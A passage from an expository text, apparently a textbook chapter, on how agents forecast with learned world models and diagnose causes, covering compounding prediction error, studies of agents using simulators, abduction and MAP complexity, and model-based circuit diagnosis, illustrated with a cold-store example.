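Orders may also be lost because a lorry breaks down, so the product isn't the probability of the outcome, as with the barometer and the storm.

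### How forecasts go wrong

Some states have several possible futures. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the power returns almost at once and a 30% chance that it stays off all day. In three hours the store will be at 3 °C in the first case and about 6.1 °C in the second. The average, 3.9 °C, is within the limit, but there is a 30% chance of exceeding it. An agent can recognize branching when the same starting state leads to different results on different occasions, some above its forecast and some below. It should then follow each branch separately, but ten yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 futures, so it will have to merge or drop most of them.

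Branches often come from other people's choices. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), researchers had an agent plan inside a language model that simulated a multiplayer game, then replayed the agent's orders in the real game engine. When the simulation left out the other players' moves, the plans appeared more successful in the simulation than they were in the real game.

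A model can also omit a condition that always held while the agent was learning, such as a shut door. The first time someone leaves the door open, the store will warm faster than predicted. Such errors usually occur together and in the same direction, so the agent can look for what the failed predictions have in common and add the missing precondition.

An agent finds it harder to detect when it is using a model outside the range in which it learned it. The rule from the first example, that the store warms by a degree an hour, works well for two hours. After a day it predicts 27 °C, which is hotter than the air outside, while the equation with a 20-hour time constant gives 18.4 °C. An impossible value reveals the error, but many bad forecasts look plausible. The agent can check whether its inputs resemble those it learned from. It can also train several models on the same data and see where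 they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on learning by trial and error, illustrates this method with models that each predict the next state.

When an agent predicts several steps ahead, each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. A small error may therefore produce a state unlike any in the training data, where the model is likely to make a larger error. This can happen even when nothing unusual occurs in the world.

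### How accuracy falls with the horizon

Researchers have known about this problem for years. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) cites work on it by Talvitie from 2017 and Lambert and colleagues from 2022. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most *ε* and multiplies the existing error by at most *L*. After *H* steps the total is at most

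*ε* × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*H*−1))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits a bound of this kind to Asadi and colleagues in 2018. In the cold store *L* is 0.975, since two stores at slightly different temperatures both drift towards 25 °C and so towards each other. Errors of 0.01 °C a step can therefore add up to at most 0.4 °C. In a system where *L* is 1.2, the same errors could reach 1.9 °C after 20 steps and 73 °C after 40. A forecaster should check whether small differences in the system shrink or grow before deciding how far ahead to predict.

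In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the decline for language models that predict the state of a simulated company. They scored each prediction out of 100 on the company's cash, subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues.

| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed each predicted state back in | 92.2 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
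| Predict the final state directly | 92.3 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| List the changes at every step in one pass | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.2, with prompting only | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Repeat the last observation | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |

A prediction earns credit for anything that hasn't changed, so even repeating the last observation scores 59. These scores are therefore not probabilities. If they were, and the steps were independent, the first method would fall to about 45 after ten steps instead of 72.

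The third method, which Wang and colleagues developed, asks the model to write out only what each action changes, and ordinary code then applies the changes. It beat the first method by an average of 5.6 points, but it also had extra training rewards. With matched training, the lead was 3.1 points. On a set of text adventure games, a model that fed its predictions back in predicted the score best one step ahead, with an average error of 0.22 points against 1.28 for the third method. At 20 steps, its error was 4.69, against 2.20 for the third method.

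Wang and colleagues also added a false fact to the starting description, a weekly loss of $5,000 that never happened. The method that feeds its predictions back in then lost 11.1 points on average, and the new method lost 1.7. An irrelevant false fact barely affected either method. Before its final stage of training, the new method lost 5.4 points, so its structure accounts for only part of the improvement.

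Robots' predictions show the same decline over much shorter periods. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that takes short steps with one that takes long steps, predicting up to two seconds ahead. From 1.5 seconds onwards, one long step was more accurate than a string of short ones. In the cold-store calculation, shorter steps are better because the equation is correct and only the arithmetic is approximate, but a learned model adds a new error every time the agent uses it. In the example runs in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a baseline model's predicted images were severely corrupted by step 100 on all three tasks from one benchmark. A different training scheme preserved the images better.

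How accurately an agent predicts one step is a poor guide to how well it will plan over many. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a test of three versions of one world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better over short distances. Over the longer distance, the two most accurate did worse than choosing actions at random, and the most accurate did worst of all. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so accuracy may not be the reason.

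Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested long runs by having agents choose actions in a simulator and then replaying those actions in the real environment. The simulator was a language model trained on the environment's responses. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the agents chose in the real game. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the figure was 67%. The store's search results are too varied to predict, and when runs began with real search results, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. An agent should therefore replace predictions with observations wherever it can easily get them.

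The simulators were also less reliable with agents unlike those in their training data. In a science game, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour scored 49% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from a mixture of agents raised the score to 81%.

### Does simulating an action help an agent choose it?

A language-model agent can propose several actions, predict the result of each and take the action that scores best. Or it can simulate only the action it is about to take, as a final check. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, treats these as the two main uses of prediction when choosing an action.

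The final check helps when a mistake can't be undone. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, GPT-5's from 51% to 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. With a limit of 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell back to 26%.

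However, agents with access to a good simulator don't necessarily perform better. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that handle images and text an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions. Average success across four kinds of task fell for six models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to use the simulator made the results even worse.

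Qian and colleagues blame the way agents use forecasts, since many repeated their simulations without making progress. The study's protocol may also be partly responsible, because it counts simulated and real steps towards the same limit, so an agent that simulates more has fewer chances to act.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the benefit of a correct forecast from the benefit of extra text. At 1,590 decision points in ALFWorld, they gave three open models four possible actions, each with a note, and used a planning program to find the best action. Notes giving the true result of each action raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. Notes giving the model's own predictions changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.1 points, and neutral text of the same length had a similarly small effect.

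Whether an action was possible mattered most. When it was impossible, the smallest model, Llama-8B, still predicted success 86% of the time. The two larger models made this mistake about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they spotted were mostly ones they would have rejected anyway. Llama-8B did gain 5 points from predictions written by one of the larger models, Qwen-27B. So a forecast helps with a single choice if it contains something the agent hasn't already taken into account. This may also explain the WebShop gains, because that simulator had learned from the shop's own responses.

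Over whole games, however, Qwen-27B succeeded 81.3% of the time when it scored actions without notes and 90.3% when it simulated them first, even though two-thirds of the objects it expected to find weren't there. With a note that only repeated what it had last seen at each place, it succeeded 87.3% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore came from reminding the agent of what it had already seen, which a record of earlier observations can also do with little computation.

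With simulation, the other large model, Gemma-31B, improved from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it had reached 77.6% by taking its first choice of action. Simulation only made up for most of the drop caused by scoring the actions.

Comparing more candidates can make an agent overconfident. In one of the tasks in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, the predicted benefit grew as the agent considered more actions, but the real benefit didn't. Noisy forecasts should produce this pattern, since the action with the highest score is often the one whose benefit was most overestimated. An agent can limit the problem by favouring a new action only when its predicted advantage is larger than the usual forecast error.

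All these tests used small or older models, so they don't settle how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain.

### Must a capable agent contain a predictive model?

In a certain class of environments, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned to predict, so it can't avoid these difficulties by learning only good responses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing that anyone who can question such an agent can recover the probabilities that govern its environment from its choices alone.

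In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose each attempt to restart a stopped compressor succeeds with unknown probability *p*. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then have at most *k* successes in 50 attempts, or press button B and then have more than *k*. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If we repeat the choice with increasing values of *k* and the agent switches from B to A at around 15, then *p* must be about 15/50, or 0.3.

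The theorem describes an agent by two numbers. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in the goals it can handle, and *δ* is its failure rate, meaning that its chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability *P* is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

With 50 restarts, the goal has depth 101, because each restart counts as two sub-goals (the attempt and its result) and the first button press adds one. With *δ* at 0.1 and *P* at 0.3, the error is at most 0.07. Reducing it to 0.007 would require goals about a hundred times as deep.

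This standard allows large relative errors for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the same agent's error could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable by this standard and still know almost nothing about how often a rare event, such as a power failure, occurs.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent can choose perfectly even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions.

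Those conditions are strict. The environment must have finitely many states, its probabilities must never change, and the agent must observe it completely. The agent must be able to get from every state to every other, and it must always respond in the same way to the same history and goal. A cold store violates several of these conditions because its insulation ages, the agent can't see a loose plug, and spoiled stock never becomes fresh again.

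*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions by extending the result to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about compressors.

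Thórisson and Talbot rely on a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, which they read as proving that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way.

Their own theorem has limits that matter for explanation. When two variables change in the same step, as the clock and the compressor do in a power cut, the recovered probabilities generally aren't enough to tell whether one causes the other. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent ever runs its model forward. The information may exist only in the pattern of its choices, and an agent whose choices already reflect what it knows would gain little from writing out a forecast before each one, as Chen and Chen found for single decisions.

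## Finding candidate causes

The agent's models predict one outcome when the compressor stops, a warmer store, but they allow many possible causes when the agent knows only that the store is warm. The compressor may have stopped, someone may have left the door open, or a lorry may have just delivered warm stock. A power cut, a blown fuse or a worn motor could in turn have stopped the compressor. If every effect had four possible causes, tracing the warm store back five steps would give the agent 4⁵ = 1,024 chains of causes to consider.

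Forecasts can branch too, but only because of chance or something the agent doesn't know about the present. Backward reasoning can branch even if the agent has perfect models and knows everything about the present, because different pasts can end in the same state. If the store is at 6 °C with its compressor running and its door shut, the power may have failed an hour ago, or someone may have propped the door open and then closed it.

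### Counting the combinations

Several causes can also act together, so the agent has to consider sets of causes. If there are 30 possible faults, each either present or absent, there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations, and each additional possible fault doubles that number. An agent that tested a thousand combinations a second would need more than 12 days to test them all. If it assumed that there were at most two faults, it would have only 466 combinations to test (one with no faults, 30 with one and 435 with two), which would take about half a second.

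| Possible faults | All combinations | At most two faults | At most three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 176 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 466 | 4,526 |
| 54 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,486 | 26,290 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,051 | 166,751 |

*Abduction by classification and assembly* describes Red-2, a program for identifying antibodies in blood, which builds its conclusions from 54 basic hypotheses. Many combinations of these hypotheses are contradictory, but a very large number remain.

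The risk of setting a limit depends on how common the faults are. Suppose each of the 30 faults is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. When at least one fault is present, the chance that there are three or more is only about 1.3%, so a limit of two is reasonable. If each fault is present 10% of the time, that chance rises to 61%, and a limit of two will usually exclude the true explanation. The agent may not notice, because a wrong combination of two faults may fit its observations.

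Faults with a common cause are especially easy to miss. If lightning burns out the compressor, the fan and the thermometer, a limit of two faults rules out the correct combination. The agent can avoid this by listing a lightning strike as a separate hypothesis, so that all three failures count as one.

### The formal problem

Tom Bylander and three colleagues gave a widely used definition of the problem in 1991. As Thagard and Shelley (1997), in *Abductive reasoning*, restate it, an abduction problem has four parts:

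- *D*, a finite set of data to explain
- *H*, a finite set of individual hypotheses
- *e*, a function that gives the data explained by each set of hypotheses
- *pl*, a function that gives the plausibility of each set of hypotheses

A set of hypotheses is an explanation if it accounts for all of *D* and no proper subset of it does. The task is to find a best explanation, meaning one that no other explanation exceeds in plausibility. Some sets may not be ranked against each other, so a problem can have several best explanations.

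Suppose a clock and a compressor have both stopped, and the agent's hypotheses are a power cut, a loose clock plug and a blown compressor fuse. The power cut explains both stoppages, while the loose plug explains only the clock's and the blown fuse only the compressor's. The possible explanations are therefore the power cut alone, or the loose plug and blown fuse together. A power cut plus a loose plug doesn't count, because the power cut already explains both stoppages.

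An agent can easily find an explanation if all the hypotheses are compatible and adding one never makes a set explain less. The agent starts with all the hypotheses and checks that together they explain the data. It then tries removing each in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining ones still explain the data. With 30 hypotheses, this takes 31 checks.

Computer scientists use complexity classes to describe the harder cases. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP contains those for which a method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. No known method solves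 every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and none exists unless P and NP are the same class, which few researchers expect.

Bylander and colleagues proved, in results first published in 1994, that finding the best explanation is NP-hard in general. *The computational complexity of abduction* (2009), a book chapter on these results, identifies three main reasons.

Some hypotheses are incompatible. For example, a door can't have been both open and shut all night. The agent therefore can't start by assuming every hypothesis and then remove the ones it doesn't need. Choosing one hypothesis from each of 20 such pairs gives about a million possible combinations, and the agent may discover only at the end that an early choice was wrong.

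Hypothesized causes can also cancel each other's effects. An open door lets heat in, and a compressor that is stuck on takes heat out. Either alone could explain an unusual temperature, but together they might produce a normal one. The agent therefore can't judge a set of hypotheses by testing each one separately.

Requiring the most plausible set makes the problem hard even without conflicts or cancellations. Suppose a power cut has a probability of 1%, and the loose plug and the blown fuse have 2% each. If the removal procedure starts with the least plausible hypothesis, it discards the power cut and keeps the other two. But if the three are independent, the power cut alone has a probability of 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.0096, while the plug and fuse without a power cut have 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.99, or about 0.0004. The procedure has discarded a common cause about 24 times as likely as the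 pair of coincidences it kept. An agent can avoid this error by comparing every set if it has three hypotheses, but not if it has hundreds.

Bylander and colleagues did find a restricted class of problems that an agent can solve quickly. In these problems, the hypotheses neither conflict nor cancel each other, and they have a strict order of plausibility. The removal procedure works because it avoids the least plausible hypothesis whenever it can, then the next least plausible, and so on. The resulting set may not be the most probable one, as the power cut shows.

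Thagard and Shelley object that the definition also leaves out layers of explanation, in which one hypothesis explains another. In a murder case, fingerprints on the weapon support the hypothesis that the suspect did it, and an old quarrel makes that hypothesis more plausible by explaining why the suspect would have done it. In the cold store, a stopped compressor explains the warmth, and a power cut explains the stopped compressor. An agent with only one layer of hypotheses might get no further than the compressor and never connect it with the clock.

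### When the models are rules in logic

The function *e* maps each set of hypotheses to what it explains, but a real agent has to work this out from its models. In the logical version of the problem, the models are a set of rules. A set of hypotheses explains an observation if the hypotheses are consistent with the rules and the observation follows from the hypotheses and rules together.

Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analysed this version in 1995 and proved that deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the rules can be any statements built with "and", "or" and "not". This means the problem is among the hardest in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, whose problems can involve one search inside another. The agent searches for a set of hypotheses and, for each set it tries, has to check that there is no situation in which the rules and hypotheses hold but the observation doesn't. With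 30 yes-or-no statements, there can be about a billion situations to check for each set. Even if the agent could do each check instantly, it would still have to search for the right set.

Deduction is much easier if each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows", with a single conclusion. Logicians call these Horn rules, and an agent can work out everything that follows from a set of them in time proportional to the set's length. Finding explanations is usually still hard with Horn rules. In *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, Selman and Levesque showed that an agent can generate some explanations quickly, but that deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is NP-hard. Agents often need to decide this. For example, when the clock stops, the agent needs to know whether a power cut could be part of the explanation, because a power cut would threaten the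 stock.

Restricting the rules further seldom helps. *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable* concludes that a language for rules essentially allows fast abduction only if it can't express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses. The cold store needs both, since a power cut stops the compressor and the door can't be open and shut at once. *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* examines the case in which a hypothesis or observation can be that something is false, as well as that something is true. In that case, unless P equals NP, a fast method exists only for languages in which each rule fixes a single variable or makes two variables equal or opposite. An agent can follow such rules from one variable to the next without having to choose between causes.

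Logical consequence is also too broad a test of explanation. Thagard and Shelley point out that we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. An agent that uses this test has to restrict itself to models that derive effects from causes.

### The most probable explanation in a network

Many agents store their models as a Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a table that gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, compare three questions we can put to such a network:

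- How probable are these observations?
- What is the most probable state of everything we haven't observed?
- What is the most probable state of the variables we care about, whatever the others may be?

An agent that diagnoses faults usually needs the third answer, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis. Suppose that, given a stopped clock, the probability of a loose plug is 0.4 and that of a power cut is 0.6. The power cut could have come from a storm, a severed cable or a substation fault, each with probability 0.2. The most probable complete explanation is the loose plug, at 0.4. But if the agent only needs to know whether the power is off, it should add the probabilities of the three power-cut explanations and conclude that the power is probably off. Picking the most probable state of each component separately isn't a reliable alternative, because those states may be unlikely to occur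 together.

The yes-or-no forms of the three questions belong to different complexity classes. Finding the most probable complete story is NP-complete, because the agent can easily calculate the probability of any given story but has to search for the right one. Calculating the probability of the observations is complete for PP, the class of problems that ask whether more than half of a set of possibilities meet some condition. Sampling doesn't solve these problems in general, because the margin over half may be extremely small. MAP is complete for NP^PP, because the agent has to search through the candidates and solve a counting problem to evaluate each one.

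Prediction in an unrestricted network is therefore hard as well. A fairer comparison uses polytrees, networks with only one path between any two variables. In a polytree, an agent can quickly calculate probabilities and find the most probable values for all the unobserved variables together, but Park and Darwiche proved that MAP, which finds the most probable values for only some of them, is still NP-complete.

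Park and Darwiche show that even approximating MAP within any fixed factor is NP-hard in general. This is because some candidates have a probability of exactly zero, and even a crude approximation would have to distinguish zero from a tiny positive number. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, reviews further results and concludes that finding a "good enough" explanation is also NP-hard under any reasonable definition. Kwisthout therefore rejects the common argument that the mind can avoid the difficulty simply by approximating.

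The problem can be easier if the network has low treewidth, which roughly measures how tangled the network is. Treewidth is low if the variables fall into small groups with few connections between them, and a tree has a treewidth of 1. The standard exact methods eliminate one variable at a time and build a table over the variables connected to it. If all the variables are yes-or-no, the largest table has 2,048 entries at a width of 10 and about two trillion at a width of 40. The work grows exponentially with the width but in proportion to the number of variables. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some method limits the exponential growth to one such quantity.

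Kwisthout (2015) notes in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* that exact calculation usually requires low treewidth. Low treewidth isn't always enough for MAP, however, because the agent must sum over the variables whose values it doesn't need before it looks for the most probable state of the others. This restricts the order in which it can eliminate variables and often makes the tables much larger.

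Finding the most probable explanation is easier if the agent cares about only a few variables, because it can try all their states, although it still has to calculate the probability of each. It may also be easy if one explanation is far more probable than all the others together. Kwisthout gives the example of inferring someone's goals from their actions. This is hard in general if the person has many goals at once, but becomes tractable if one combination of goals is highly probable.

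The agent can also ignore variables that hardly affect the answer, an approach Kwisthout develops in *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks*. Park and Darwiche use local search, in which the program starts with one candidate and keeps making small changes to improve it. In their experiments, local search gave much better answers than the standard shortcuts and was accurate in many cases, though no such method can guarantee a good answer every time.

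### What a worst-case result leaves open

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that, unless P equals NP, no method is fast on every case, but the cases a particular agent meets may still be easy. The cold store might have 12 possible faults, and a computer can test all 4,096 combinations almost instantly. *The computational complexity of abduction* makes the same point about small problems, and adds that for a very large one even *n*² steps may be too many.

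Large cases may also have structure that makes them easier to solve. Allemang, Tanner and colleagues (1987), in *Computational Complexity of Hypothesis Assembly*, analysed the method behind Red-2 and found that modest assumptions about the domain make it tractable, despite the enormous number of possible combinations.

Some exponential methods are faster than others. *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt, 2025) presents algorithms that beat exhaustive search for some hard abduction problems and proves limits on how much exhaustive search can be improved on for others. For example, with n = 30 variables, a method that takes 1.5ⁿ steps would need about 190,000 steps, compared with about a billion for one that takes 2ⁿ.

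Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, describes systems in first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of some kind. No procedure can always decide whether a set of such statements is consistent, so none can always compute a diagnosis. But Reiter points out that consistency is decidable in many practical settings, including digital circuits.

### Diagnosing a circuit

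Reiter's method starts from a description of how a system works when nothing is wrong. If the observations contradict that description, at least one component must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction if we assume they are faulty and the rest are working. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it would remove the contradiction.

This standard is weaker than the one in the formal abduction problem. A diagnosis has to be consistent with the observations but doesn't have to predict them, so the agent needs to know what a working multiplier does but needs no models of how components fail.

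de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, use a circuit in which three multipliers (M1 to M3) feed two adders (A1 and A2). Inputs *A*, *D* and *E* are 3, while *B* and *C* are 2. If every component works, the circuit calculates

M1: *X* = *A* × *C* = 6

M2: *Y* = *B* × *D* = 6

M3: *Z* = *C* × *E* = 6

A1: *F* = *X* + *Y* = 12

A2: *G* = *Y* + *Z* = 12

The measured outputs are *F* = 10 and *G* = 12. Each of the five components may be working or faulty, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

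The prediction that *F* is 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1. Because *F* is actually 10, these three can't all be working. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict.

The output *G* looks correct, but it produces another conflict. Suppose M1 and A1 are working. Then *X* is 6, and because *F* is 10, *Y* must be 4. If M3 is also working, *Z* is 6. If A2 is working too, *G* should be 4 + 6 = 10. But *G* is 12, so M1, M3, A1 and A2 can't all be working. To find this conflict, the program has to run the adder A1 backward, from its output to one of its inputs.

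Every diagnosis must include at least one component from each conflict, because the components in a conflict cannot all be working. A set that overlaps every conflict is called a hitting set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. In this example the conflicts are {M1, M2, A1} and {M1, M3, A1, A2}.

De Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine, builds these sets one conflict at a time. Before it finds any conflict, it assumes that no components are faulty. After finding {M1, M2, A1}, it has three candidates, {M1}, {A1} and {M2}. The other conflict also contains M1 and A1, so {M1} and {A1} survive. M2 isn't in it, so the program has to add a component to {M2}, which gives four possibilities. It discards {M1, M2} and {A1, M2}, because M1 or A1 would be enough by itself. Four diagnoses remain:

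- {M1}: the multiplier outputs 4 instead of 6.
- {A1}: the adder outputs 10 instead of 12.
- {M2, M3}: M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, so *G* still comes to 12.
- {M2, A2}: M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 but outputs 12.

The two conflicts rule out only 5 of the 32 combinations. Each of the other 27 contains at least one of the four diagnoses, so the program can represent all 27 with those four short sets instead of listing each one. This saving matters far more in a circuit with hundreds of components, where the full list would be too long to store.

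If the program had assumed a single fault, as earlier systems did, it could have stopped after finding M1 and A1, the components common to both conflicts, but it would have missed both two-fault diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams next measure *X*, the one measurement that distinguishes M1 from A1.

The short list works because adding a fault to a diagnosis never makes it inconsistent, as long as a faulty component may do anything. This changes when the agent knows how components fail. Suppose two inverters in a row each turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and can fail only by passing their input through unchanged. If the input is 0 and the output is 1, either inverter failing alone is a diagnosis, but both failing together isn't, because the faults would cancel and the output would be 0. Faults also cancel in the hard problems that Bylander and colleagues identified. Knowing how components fail rules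 out more combinations, but the agent can no longer represent the remaining ones by listing only the minimal sets.

### Ways to shrink the search

An agent can test small sets of faults first and try larger ones only when none of those fit. Reiter considered generating sets in order of size and testing each for consistency, but rejected this as too slow for large systems. With 30 components, the search is fast if the true set has one or two members, and checking every set of up to three takes only 4,526 tests. A system with 1,000 components has over 166 million sets of exactly three.

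Conflicts help by directing the search to components that could be responsible, but finding minimal conflicts and finding minimal hitting sets are both NP-hard. There may also be too many diagnoses to list. For example, ten non-overlapping conflicts of three components each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal hitting sets, each with ten components.

*How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) explains that the collection of conflicts and the collection of diagnoses each consist of the minimal hitting sets of the other. In the circuit, a set that overlaps all four diagnoses must include M1 and A1, and either M2 or both M3 and A2. The minimal sets that meet this condition are the two original conflicts. A program can therefore start from whichever collection is easier to find.

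An agent can use a constraint solver to find candidate causes without a separate step for finding conflicts. It gives each component a variable that says whether the component is faulty, and writes each component's model as a constraint that applies only if the component is working. It then runs the solver to look for a solution with no faults, then with one, and so on. The circuit has no solution without faults. With one fault allowed, the solver might return {M1}. The agent forbids solutions that include M1, runs the solver again and gets {A1}. After it forbids A1 as well, no single-fault solutions remain, but with two faults allowed the solver finds {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

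Modern solvers are often fast because, when they reach a dead end, they identify the choices that caused it and avoid repeating them. They are particularly useful if the agent needs only one diagnosis, or only the smallest ones. According to *Model-based diagnosis with multiple observations*, practical uses of model-based diagnosis include locating faults in software and debugging spreadsheets and web services, and better algorithms have allowed researchers to analyse increasingly complex systems.

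An agent can also shorten the search by drawing on past cases. Reiter contrasts diagnosis from first principles with diagnosis from experience, which relies on rules of thumb such as "in 90% of cases with these symptoms, this part has failed". The medical program MYCIN used rules of this kind. An agent can also store whole episodes. If the clock, the lights and the compressor stopped together last winter because a cleaner had hit the main switch, the agent can retrieve that episode when they stop together again. Comparing the current situation with 500 stored cases takes 500 comparisons, however many combinations of faults are possible.

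A case memory contains only past cases, so it may return last winter's cause even though an electrician has since rewired the building. It also cannot supply a cause for a new combination of faults. The agent should therefore run its models forward from the retrieved cause and check whether they predict what it now observes.

A neural network can learn to propose causes for readings that don't match any stored case. To train it, the agent chooses random sets of faults, uses its causal models to simulate the readings they would produce, and trains the network to guess the faults from the readings. Most of the computing happens during training, so the trained network can propose causes almost immediately. But it will be unreliable for faults that were rare or missing in the simulations.

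Stored cases and learned models may not propose the true cause, so it makes sense to use them before a systematic search rather than instead of one. Suppose the network's first 20 proposals include the true cause 90% of the time, and the agent tests all 4,526 combinations of up to three faults when none of the 20 fits. If wrong proposals never fit, the agent will make about 473 tests on average (20 + 0.1 × 4,526). If wrong proposals sometimes fit, it will make fewer tests but more mistakes.

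### When no stored model contains the cause

All these methods search a set of hypotheses that someone has already specified. Philosophers call this selective abduction, and distinguish it from creative abduction, in which the reasoner has to form a new hypothesis. Kwisthout observes in *Most Inforbable Explanations* that in work on Bayesian networks, the modeller usually chooses the candidates in advance. Thagard and Shelley make a similar criticism of the formal abduction problem. It starts with a fixed set *H*, so the complexity results cover the difficulty of searching that set but not of adding to it.

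An agent may have trouble recognizing that it needs a new hypothesis. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists whenever the observations are consistent with the system description, and they nearly always are if any component can fail in any way. Suppose the fault in the circuit is a damaged wire between M1 and A1, but the description doesn't list wires as things that can fail. The program will still report its four diagnoses, all of them wrong. De Kleer and Williams note that a builder could include assumptions about wiring, such as the absence of short circuits, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

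Some signs can warn the agent that its list of candidate causes may be incomplete. The agent might replace M1 and then A1 and find that the output is still wrong. If it has models of how components fail, it may find that no combination of failures predicts the readings, or that even the best one makes them very unlikely. The agent can also include "some other cause" as a hypothesis from the start. This hypothesis makes no specific predictions, but it allows for causes missing from the list.

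An agent can form a new hypothesis by combining known parts in a new arrangement. In Thagard and Shelley's Lego example, an agent that has a rule for joining blocks can explain a tower of two blocks by supposing that they were once separate and somebody joined them. By applying the rule repeatedly, it can explain towers that nobody described to it in advance. Thagard and Shelley also describe how archaeologists explained notches in a fossil skullcap from Swartkrans in South Africa by picturing two familiar things, a skull and a leopard's jaws, fitted together.

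An agent can also suppose that a cause exists before it knows what the cause is. For example, if the lights, the fan and the compressor in the east wing keep stopping together while the mains is on, an agent with no model of a distribution board can introduce an unnamed common cause. It can then find out which other devices stop at the same time and where their cables meet, which may lead it to the board. But an agent can always invent a hidden cause that fits its existing data, so it should keep the hypothesis only if it correctly predicts something outside those data, such as which other sockets will go dead.

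The hardest cases require the agent to change its models. De Kleer and Williams distinguish troubleshooting, which assumes that the model is right and the device has a fault, from forming theories, which assumes the reverse. Many definitions of abduction require a hypothesis to be consistent with what the reasoner already believes. Thagard and Shelley point out that this requirement would have ruled out natural selection, because Darwin's contemporaries believed that species were fixed.

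A reasoner can't always tell whether an unexplained observation is due to a missing object or a mistake in its models. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for an unseen planet that could cause the shift, which was reasonable because the same approach had led them to Neptune. They never found one, and Einstein eventually explained the shift with a new theory of gravity. An agent in this position can keep using its old models where they work, record what they don't explain, and search for both kinds of cause.

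## Choosing among candidate causes

Suppose the agent has found three possible causes for the office clock stopping: a fault in the clock or its plug, a blown office fuse, and a power cut. Only the power cut would also stop the compressor. Before deciding what to do, the agent needs to know how likely each cause is and what it would lose by being wrong.

### The stopped clock by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says

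P(cause | evidence) = P(evidence | cause) × P(cause) / P(evidence)

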